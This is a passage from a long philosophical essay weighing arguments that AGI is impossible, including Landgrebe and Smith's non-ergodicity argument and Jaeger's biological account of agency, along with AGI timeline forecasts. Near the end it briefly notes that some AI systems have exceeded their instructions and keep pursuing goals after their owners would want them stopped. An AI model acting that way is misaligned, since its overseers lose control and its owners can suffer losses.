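2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to M, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the only human-like behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is one half.
3. If a perfect program exists, M will produce a program that beats one half by a non-negligible margin, after repeated runs if necessary.
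4. If no program does noticeably better than chance, M cannot produce one that does.
5. Testing M's program on fresh examples therefore reveals which case is true. M has solved Perfect-vs-Chance in a feasible time, which contradicts its intractability, so M cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the second step changes D from a distribution of human behaviour to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the strange distributions that Perfect-vs-Chance allows. Such a method would not provide a way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

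Human behaviour is highly structured. A person choosing a chess move almost always obeys the rules, and what people see has patterns that random dots lack. Structure can make an otherwise hard problem easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is, as far as anyone knows, intractable in general, but it is easy if all the cities lie along one road. To show that learning from people is intractable, someone would have to show that human behaviour resembles the hard cases.

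Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks machines can already learn. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step still goes through, so learning to classify those photographs should be intractable. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. Strictly, success at one size does not disprove a claim about how difficulty grows with size, and Guerzhoy allows a remote theoretical possibility that classifying ImageNet is intractable. But the same proof would also cover a program that learns to tell dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. Nobody thinks that task is hard, and there is no similar possibility that it is intractable.

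Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy considers this reply but finds the restriction too weak, because it still allows gibberish that no human would produce and behaviour generated by a cryptographic function, which engineers design so that nobody can work backwards from its outputs.

A better defence of the proof might start from the fact that people can carry out algorithms. If human behaviour includes the results of almost any calculation, some of it may be as hard to learn as the proof requires. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do much more with pen and paper, but that leaves a record of the intermediate steps, which makes the behaviour easier for a system to learn. Removing the steps from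 the data would make the problem hard again, but only artificially, since no person could learn to predict messages in a secret code from the messages alone either.

The kind of learning system also matters. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, and the bias of the networks that first mastered ImageNet suited natural images. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch publication on language and literature, summarises the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A successful engineer would make such assumptions. Nobody knows whether any bias would make human-level behaviour learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that one would. His paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

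The only part of the proof that holds up is a result computer scientists have known since the 1980s, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Even if the proof worked as intended, it would rule out only creating human-level systems by learning from data. It would not apply to a handwritten program or an emulation made by scanning a brain, so the claim about "creating" human-level systems is broader than the theorem.

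That broader claim also faces an objection from evolution. Guerzhoy argues that if it were intractable for any physical process to produce human-level intelligence, its appearance on Earth would have been exponentially unlikely, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. A defender could accept that human-level intelligence arose by luck, for the reason that Shulman and Bostrom gave against the evolutionary argument. It would be simpler to restrict the claim to learning from recorded human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

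### Complex systems and the missing model

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping claim of all, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They set it out in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022 with a second edition in 2025, and defended it again in October 2026. Rapaport reconstructs the argument of the first edition roughly as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
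2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
4. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system never settles into equilibrium, its parts depend on one another, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. The range of states open to it can also change over time. A conversation is complex in this sense because each remark changes what the speakers intend and what would count as a sensible reply.

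The formal core of the argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs:

lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side averages a single process X over an ever longer time T, and the right side averages over all the ways the process could go. In an idealised bottle of still water, a single molecule visits each part of the bottle, over a long enough time, as often as the molecules in general do, so watching one molecule gives the same average as surveying all of them.

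Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can come apart. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The expected growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth across all players rises by 5% a round. But over a long run a single player wins about half the rounds and loses the other half, and the growth factor per round along that path is

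√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. For players who start with $100, the two averages soon have little to do with each other.

| Rounds | Expected wealth across all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, fewer than one player in seven still has the original $100. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

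The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it also counts against the claim that nobody can model a non-ergodic process, because two multipliers and the odds of a fair coin produce every number in the table. A program could estimate all of them from a few hundred rounds and advise players to stop. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack such regular patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that lack of patterns, and non-ergodicity alone is not enough. They would have to show that human behaviour has too few patterns to learn, yet they themselves describe large language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right.

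### From no guarantee to certain failure

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through the quantity that training reduces, the average error on *n* known examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *f* is the trained system, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far off the system was. In statistical theory, this average estimates the error in use, assuming that the data in training and in use come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that no earlier sample covered, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the assumption always fails and that excellent results in training do not guarantee future performance.

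Landgrebe and Smith are right that a trained system is not guaranteed to work when new cases differ from its training data (distribution shift), but it can still succeed. Suppose two programs are trained to add numbers of up to six digits. One memorises many sums, and the other learns the rule for carrying digits. Given seven-digit numbers, the first fails and the second answers correctly, although the distribution has shifted by the same amount for both. How a system copes with a shift depends on what it has learned and on how the new cases differ from the old ones. To prove that machines cannot reach general intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every trainable system must fail on some of the shifts that general intelligence has to handle, and distribution shift by itself does not show that.

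Guerzhoy argues that whether past experience is a useful guide to the future depends on what the universe is like, so an argument that learning must fail needs evidence about the universe as well as mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. The brain has no mathematical guarantee that past experience will be a useful guide, so it is unclear why a machine should need one.

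Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that continually renewed tests, with material kept out of training, will show that machines cannot handle sequences they have never encountered. They concede that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to prevent contamination, and that flaws in other benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. Partial success on new material is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to handle it, though it would be compatible with a ceiling below the human level.

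### Whether a machine needs the model

Rapaport's main reply is that a machine can match human performance without perfectly emulating the brain, which undermines the third premise of his reconstruction. He compares the premise to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He also argues that imperfect models may be necessary. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would have more information than one who measured pressure and temperature, but would fly worse. Animals' senses also discard most of what reaches them, because an animal that attended to everything could not act in time.

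Landgrebe and Smith answer in their book that even approximate models must fail, because their errors grow exponentially. That is a serious problem for a forecast that no one corrects. Weather forecasters deal with it by starting again from new observations, and drivers by watching the road. A machine that takes in new information at every turn of a conversation does not have to predict the whole conversation in advance.

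The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that cannot be modelled well enough for reliable technological predictions, so the brain counts as complex only if no such model of it is available. Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite, take the opposite view and call complex systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they cite no law against AGI comparable to the known laws of physics that forbid perpetual motion. They support their claim that mathematicians will never find the required methods partly by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

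Evolution poses a further problem, because it produced brains without a model of them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution made living organisms, whereas a computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model. If so, brains don't show that a computer could do what they do, but they still show that a process can produce intelligence without anyone understanding or predicting the result. Training a neural network can also produce results that no one understands or predicted.

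Landgrebe and Smith also count the trained network as a model, an implicit one built by optimisation, and they consider it inadequate. But people can judge a trained network's adequacy only by how well it works, so their inability to write down the equations of a brain does not settle whether the network is adequate.

They also reply to those who hope to simulate a brain exactly, as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would allow. They argue that such a simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict the open environment around it. That seems true, but every human being also follows a single path through a non-ergodic world and cannot fully predict the environment. A simulation that coped as well as the person it copied would already have human-level intelligence.

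The parts of the argument differ in scope. The claim about distribution shift applies only to systems that learn from data, but the claim about missing models would apply to every computer program, even one written by hand, because Landgrebe and Smith think that every program depends on a model. To exclude all machines, they also need to rule out artificial organisms, and their book argues that people cannot engineer life because living things and their parts are also complex systems. This last step is especially weak, since people often build things that they cannot model completely. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that cannot be analyzed exactly include steam engines and computers.

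The second edition adds an argument about practical intelligence, the skill that unconsciously guides most human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. Much of this skill does go unrecorded, which makes it hard for a system to learn from text. But a robot that practised a task would generate its own data, and Landgrebe and Smith would need a further argument to show that such data could never be enough.

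Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at best, that statistical learning with neural networks will not produce AGI by itself. He was inclined to agree with that much in 2023, and proposed combining such networks with explicit reasoning and common-sense knowledge.

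## The view that only living things can be agents

The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks biology is missing from the debate about machine intelligence. He begins with single cells, which have no brain, and looks for what they have that programs lack, whereas Landgrebe and Smith begin with the difficulty of modelling a brain. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he concludes that a program cannot be an agent, even inside a robot, and that AGI is therefore extremely unlikely to come from present kinds of AI. If anyone ever creates it, he expects it to come out of a biological laboratory.

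### What cells have and programs lack

For Jaeger, the most important difference is autopoiesis, a system's continual making and repair of its own parts. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and assemble into working parts only if the chemistry inside the cell stays within narrow limits. The membrane keeps it within those limits by controlling what enters and leaves, and the metabolism supplies the material for the membrane. Theorists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. A candle flame lacks it because, although a flow of energy also sustains the flame, the flame doesn't make its own wick.

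A cell that stops doing this work falls apart, so Jaeger regards staying alive as the cell's own goal. Swimming towards sugar serves that goal. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require consciousness, intention or a nervous system.

A program does no work to stay in existence. Someone can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will run as well as before. A person supplies the target function that determines what counts as success for it. Jaeger accepts that programs can have operational independence, meaning that they can choose among tasks without anyone intervening, but he thinks they always do so on somebody's behalf. He says the same of large language models, because their developers set them the task of completing text, however broad that task is.

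Cells and computers also differ in how their physical and symbolic sides relate. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, DNA specifies the enzymes, and enzymes read the DNA. The DNA does not specify how a protein folds into its working shape. That depends on physics and on conditions the whole cell maintains. A comparable computer would run a program that built the processor it was running on. Jaeger argues that putting an ordinary program in a robot does not remove this difference, because engineers still have to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

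The remaining difference is between what the statistician Leonard Savage called small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has specified every possible state and move. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to identify a problem before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks that programs always operate in small worlds, however much data they learn from, because someone chose the format of everything they receive.

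He does not deny that computers can simulate much of what cells do. Researchers have produced self-copying patterns in simple computer models, and programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks a simulation of a cell would be incomplete, and that simulating a process differs from carrying it out. A simulated membrane, for example, does not physically contain anything. This distinction matters if being an agent means physically keeping oneself going. It matters much less for capability, because a simulated accountant would do sums as correctly as a real one.

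### How a claim about goals becomes a claim about ability

Jaeger gets from agency to AGI through a definition. He adapts a list by the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat, on which general intelligence requires:

- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- common-sense knowledge
- defining and adjusting goals autonomously
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

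Jaeger thinks people can formalise only the top three items on the list of what general intelligence requires, and learning only in part. The list includes goal-setting, and he thinks only agents can set their own goals, so in his view a system that is not an agent cannot have general intelligence.

People who use AGI to mean matching humans across nearly all cognitive tasks don't have to accept that general intelligence requires final goals of one's own. Suppose a hospital tells a system to do something about waiting times. The system must work out which waits do the most harm, choose intermediate aims and drop the ones that don't help. It can do all of this well while the purpose remains the hospital's. If general intelligence is defined as requiring final goals of one's own, no tool will ever have it, but that definition doesn't limit which jobs a tool could do.

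The other disputed items on the list concern ability. Whether a system can handle ambiguous requests, for example, does not depend on whose goals it has. Jaeger predicts that programs may outdo people at well-defined tasks but cannot compete with them at tasks that require common sense, a change of perspective or making sense of an ill-defined problem. His reason is that programs cannot tell what is relevant. If he is right, this limit matters under any definition.

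### The problem of relevance

An earlier, narrower version of the problem comes from logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of AI, described what became known as the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. A program that paints a block needs statements that the block has not moved, that the other blocks have kept their colours, and so on indefinitely.

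The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so the robot pulls out both. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, but the bomb goes off before it finishes. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room identifying thousands of things to ignore.

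The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought its mistake was trying to capture intelligence in explicit facts and rules. A rule for picking out relevant facts needs another rule about when to apply it, and that rule needs another, and so on. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and practised skills. They live in a familiar world, where some things strike them as important before they start to reason.

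Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turned this into an argument about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. Their main example is an engine block. It is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Their argument runs:

1. A general intelligence must be able to improvise, which means finding new uses for things.
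2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from objects and properties that someone has defined.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a use that was not already implicit in those definitions.
5. So no algorithm can achieve AGI, whether or not it controls a robot.

The argument's weak point is that "implicit" can cover a great deal. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a short set of rules can generate sentences that no one has ever written. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could discover the coconut trick if it had the facts that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. By the same reasoning, a good physics simulator, given only shapes, weights and hardness, would implicitly contain the answers to countless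 questions that its programmers never considered.

Roli and colleagues would answer that somebody still had to decide to include shape, weight and hardness as properties. They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, but whose rules no longer apply once someone brings scissors and tape. This is a fair criticism of the planning programs they describe, which work from a hand-written list of objects and actions. It is less convincing against a system that learns from images, sound and touch, because such a system has a fixed format for its signals but no fixed list of what they might mean. Human eyes also have a fixed set of receptor types, and we don't conclude from this that people live in a small world.

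Roli and colleagues also claim that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model does have such a history, in the parameters it acquired during training and the text it is currently working with. The commenter is right that the same input produces different outputs in differently trained models, but does not address the rest of their claim, that an organism's history matters because the organism has been rebuilding itself throughout.

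Some of the best evidence against the prediction about ability comes from people who share Jaeger's biological idea of agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe a long period in which machines could beat people at tasks with clear rules, while people remained better at open conversation, humour and common sense, for roughly the reasons Dreyfus had given. They think that language models have ended this division. The models translate with attention to context and explain jokes. They have also made the Winograd schema challenge, a well-known test of common sense, obsolete. It asks, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Barandiaran and Almendros also report unpredictable failures and weaknesses in complex planning, so they do not claim that the models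 have mastered everything Dreyfus thought out of reach.

Dreyfus's regress may still be fatal to systems built from explicit rules, but a language model does not need its rules written down. For each word it processes, it uses parameters adjusted in training to calculate how much weight to give every earlier word. This is a crude way to pick out what matters without anyone having to list the relevant facts beforehand.

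Jaeger could reply that the weights reflect what is relevant to a task someone set, and that nothing is relevant to the program itself. That seems correct, but the argument treats these two kinds of relevance as one. A lawyer's assistant has to find the clause that matters to the case but doesn't have to care about the outcome. Performing general tasks requires finding what matters for a purpose, and only independent agency could require that something matter to the system itself.

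Researchers have begun to treat the ability to find what matters as an engineering problem. *Realize What Matters* (2026) draws on the psychologist John Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, an account of how people focus on the right information among endless alternatives. The paper derives computational principles from this theory for organising the large amounts of material that a reasoning system has to handle. It adopts Vervaeke's view that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction with the surroundings. But Vervaeke co-wrote *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which holds that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational.

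*Closing the Loop* (2024) accepts that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, but objects that Jaeger and his co-authors ignore unconventional forms of computation. It models the self-making of early life as a network of communicating machines that could compute more than a Turing machine can. If such a network could be built, showing that no algorithm can do something would no longer show that no machine can. So far this is only a mathematical model, and nobody has built a computer with that power.

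Jaeger has kept this view as language models have improved. According to the notes for a July podcast episode, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he sees the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. This ability is harder to test than common sense, because someone has to decide what counts as a good choice of problem.

### Conditions that do not mention life

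Jaeger relies on an older account of agency that is less restrictive than his own. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out to replace definitions under which almost anything with sensors would count as an agent. Under their definition, a system must meet three conditions.

The system must have **individuality**, which means that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by making its own boundary, whereas a clock is a single thing only because people find it useful to treat its parts as one.

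**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is still acting. They settled on the ability to change the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

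Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its surroundings. The top two equations are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they interact, and *p* is some part of it. The bottom equation breaks the symmetry by letting the system alter *p* for a period *T*. A woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way, mostly because of gravity. But the diver's own muscles changed her situation from standing on rock to falling.

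**Normativity** requires the system to regulate its interactions according to a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in the person's body but serve no such norm, so they are not actions. A planet does not meet this condition either, because it cannot fail to follow its orbit.

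A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not count as the agent in that interaction, because the mother provides the warmth, even though it meets the kitten's needs. Barandiaran and colleagues require an organisation that helps to sustain itself by regulating its interactions with its surroundings, and they say that agency is not restricted to living organisms. Living things are their clearest example, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to humans.

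Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. A conversation ordinarily leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They find that it partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition, because it produces replies but is not the origin and sustained source of the exchange. They call it a "library-that-talks". They don't conclude that the models are stupid or harmless, and they criticise people who dismiss the models as mere statistics for overlooking what the models can do.

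*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a threshold other than self-maintenance, one that requires neither life nor consciousness. It defines an agent as a system that can have things "up to" it, in the way that it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table. What the system does must depend on its surroundings, on its repertoire of possible actions and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models are not agents yet, but suggest that adding a lasting memory and specialised tools might bring them closer. The standard is reasonable, and a future machine might meet it, but Jaeger's clearest example of an agent, a single-celled organism, doesn't, because its response to light seems to depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its own experience.

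### Agency as a matter of function or degree

Other philosophers judge whether a system is an agent by what it does, not by how it came to exist or whether it maintains itself. Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour: using physics, using knowledge of how it was designed, or assuming that it will do whatever is sensible given its beliefs and desires. Almost nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by tracing its electronics, but a good player can often predict them by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this third way is all it takes for a system to really have beliefs and desires.

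Critics object that this makes it too easy to attribute goals, since someone could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett replies that this description adds little, because anyone can predict a thermostat's behavior just as well from its design. He also argues that no sharp line separates a thermostat from a system with richer beliefs. His account explains why it is useful to talk about a program's goals, but it was not meant to identify goals that belong to a system in Jaeger's stronger sense.

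Two more recent philosophers require more than predictability for agency, but not self-maintenance. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that systems trained by reward and penalty meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) profiles each system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons.

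Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use a profile, which scores a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. A system can score much higher on one dimension than on another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, gets 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality, because it acts only on a simulated board. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but 2 for generality.

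Kasirzadeh and Gabriel meant these scores to help regulators, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a car's goals are its own. But their rules for combining impact and environment would, oddly, give a thermostat a 3 for efficacy, well above AlphaGo, because it has a small effect on a physical room. They also acknowledge that people disagree about what a system's goals really are, and measure how complicated the goals are instead. A high score for goal complexity means that a system can break a difficult goal into parts, which it could do whether or not it obeyed people.

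Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to the view, held by the philosophers John Symons and Syed Abumusab, that agency comes in degrees. They argue that people treat an agent differently from a thing that merely resembles one, because people trust agents but only rely on machines. But a scale can have a threshold, as age does for adulthood, so one can describe a thing's agency as a profile and still require a minimum for it to count as an agent.

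### Six cases

The table compares how the two kinds of account treat the same systems. The robot is an imaginary one that works in a mine, recharges itself and replaces worn parts with ones it makes from ore.

| System | Jaeger | Conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues | Dennett's intentional stance | Scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Fails on individuality and normativity | Applies, but adds almost nothing | One task and one simple goal |
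| Bacterium | Agent | Meets all three | Applies in a simple way | Designed for AI, not organisms |
| Chess program | Not an agent | Fails on individuality and normativity | Applies well | Probably like AlphaGo: autonomy 3, efficacy 1, goal complexity 2, generality 1 |
| Company | Not an agent apart from its people | Arguable | Applies well | Designed for AI, not groups |
| Language model with tools | Not an agent | Fails on individuality and normativity, and partly on asymmetry | Applies well | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024: 3, 3, 4 and 3 |
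| Self-repairing robot | Not an agent while people supply its goals | Could meet all three | Applies well | Depends on its work; self-repair earns nothing directly |

Barandiaran and colleagues classify the bacterium themselves, and Barandiaran and Almendros classify the language model. The other entries in their column come from applying the conditions, and the company is the hardest to classify. It replaces its staff, defends its property and has to earn money or disappear, which looks like self-maintenance governed by a norm. But its boundary depends on law, so its identity partly depends on other people granting it. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2025) compares these conditions with the traditional philosophical account based on intentions. She argues that only the conditions can be used to show that a system is an autonomous agent when it contains humans but is not itself human.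 She also notes that the conditions do not include being alive.

The robot separates Jaeger from the people whose account he uses. If it had to keep working to stay intact, made every part of itself including its processor, and adjusted its behaviour to avoid breaking down, it would be difficult to say which of the three conditions it failed. Jaeger considers something like this too. He says that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals, which would need an unknown kind of computer architecture and much more adaptable materials than people have now. He doubts that anyone will overcome these obstacles soon, if ever. But this is a claim about engineering, and a much weaker one than the claim that only living things can be agents. (He could call such a robot alive, but then the stronger claim would be true by definition.)

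A language model with tools can book flights, write programs and recover from its own errors. On functional accounts such as Dennett's, each of these abilities gives it more agency, so longer and more complicated unsupervised work is strong evidence of agency. Such work is irrelevant on biological accounts such as Jaeger's, because no amount of skill at tasks makes the model maintain itself.

### Whose goals are they?

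Jaeger says that an algorithm's goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside". If this means only that something outside the algorithm caused them, the same is true of the goals of living things. Natural selection gave bacteria their attraction to sugar and gave humans hunger, fear and an interest in what others think of them. Humans get many of their other goals from parents and schools. A woman who became a doctor because her mother was one still has the goal of curing her patients.

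Defenders can reply that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no purposes to impose. But suppose a laboratory assembles a bacterium, molecule by molecule, to digest spilled oil, and it is identical to one that evolved. Both make and repair themselves in the same way, and both die if they fail. It would be strange to say that only the evolved bacterium has goals. Jaeger in particular would have trouble saying so, because he expects any real AGI to come from a biological laboratory, where people would presumably have designed it for a purpose.

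His better answer is that a goal belongs to a system if pursuing it is part of how the system maintains itself, whatever first caused the goal. This handles both bacteria, and it excludes the trading program, which is not harmed when it loses money. Barandiaran and colleagues extend the idea to norms that people learn from society. Such a norm becomes a person's own when she internalizes it, acts on it and is affected by whether she succeeds.

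Many human goals have little to do with staying alive, and some work against it, which is a problem for this view. Jaeger notes that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves for their relatives, and he treats suicide as a peculiarly human exception. But a hunger striker's goal also seems to be fully her own. On this view, it can count as her own only if a person also maintains an identity, a set of commitments or a way of life, and the goal helps to sustain those. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this kind of self-maintenance for psychological and cultural forms of life. But if self-maintenance includes keeping up commitments, it is less obvious that it requires a metabolism. A machine that kept a lasting memory, formed commitments and revised its behaviour to preserve them would at least be a candidate for agency.

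A different test is whether a goal came about in the right way. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call behaviour authentic if it is not the product of manipulation or distorting influence. By that standard, upbringing usually leaves a person's goals her own, and brainwashing does not. It is hard to say whether training a language model is more like upbringing or brainwashing. Training changes the model's parameters directly, without its agreement, and developers can repeat it until they get the behaviour they want. But the model had no earlier goals for the first round of training to distort, and small children don't agree to their upbringing either.

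The premise that externally caused goals are never one's own therefore fails as it stands. Jaeger's argument can still rest on some real differences between present AI and organisms. A language model does not rebuild itself, it has nothing to lose, and its owner can change its aims by retraining it. These are good reasons to deny that it is an independent agent in the strong sense, but they come from how people currently build machines rather than from the nature of machines.

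They also do little to support Jaeger's reassurance that an autonomous AGI with the wrong goals is extremely unlikely to escape human control. He thinks people should worry about narrow AI instead. But a system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it long after that person would have wanted it to stop, and some AI systems have already gone beyond their instructions. If a badly specified goal leads a trading program to ruin its owner, the losses are the same whether or not the goal was the program's own.

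## The view that human-level machines are possible but far off

Some of the best-known critics of present AI accept the argument from physics that a machine could match people across general tasks, but think it will take much longer than AI companies expect. They base this view on a list of things that people do well and present systems do badly.

People with short timelines accept much of the same list of unsolved problems, so much of the disagreement is about how long they will take to solve. In April, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). As recently as December 2025, his estimate was five to ten years.

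### The wrong method or a long road

In September 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). This is a separate claim from saying that nothing will get there for a long time. LeCun evidently thinks another method is worth trying now, since he had already left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) makes the broader claim that deep neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI, which would count against LeCun's world models too, since they are also neural networks. Doubts about the present method are common. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence,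 about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to claiming that human-level machines are far off whatever method is used. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. In 2018 he predicted that no robot before 2048 would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that none before 2050 would understand people the way a six-year-old does. Neither prediction depends on how engineers build the robot.

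Language models do not fit well with Brooks's ten to twenty years. The key paper behind them appeared in June 2017, and by 2023 people generally accepted them as the next big thing in AI, as Brooks says. He can reply that the paper built on decades of work on neural networks. But then work on the successor to language models may also have begun years ago, so the need for a new method does not by itself add decades to the forecast.

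Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks human-level machines are possible but far off. According to R&D World, he thinks that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that language models imitate only one of them. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) writes, "We won't see AGI this decade." But his standard for AGI is very high. He adopts a definition that Hassabis gave in January, under which AGI must have every human cognitive capability, including those that let Einstein devise general relativity and Picasso create a new kind of art. A system could do most office work better than the people who do it now and still not meet this definition.

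Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. According to Fortune (2025), he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, but it is earlier than the 2047 median for HLMI that Grace and colleagues reported. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy's standard for an agent was an employee or intern whom someone would hire. This standard requires ability and operational independence, but it doesn't require the system to have goals of its own.

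The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives reasons for caution but no date. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that people repeatedly mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. She also argued that they underestimate how hard it is for machines to do things humans do without effort, such as walking through a crowd or following a conversation.

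### Learning after training

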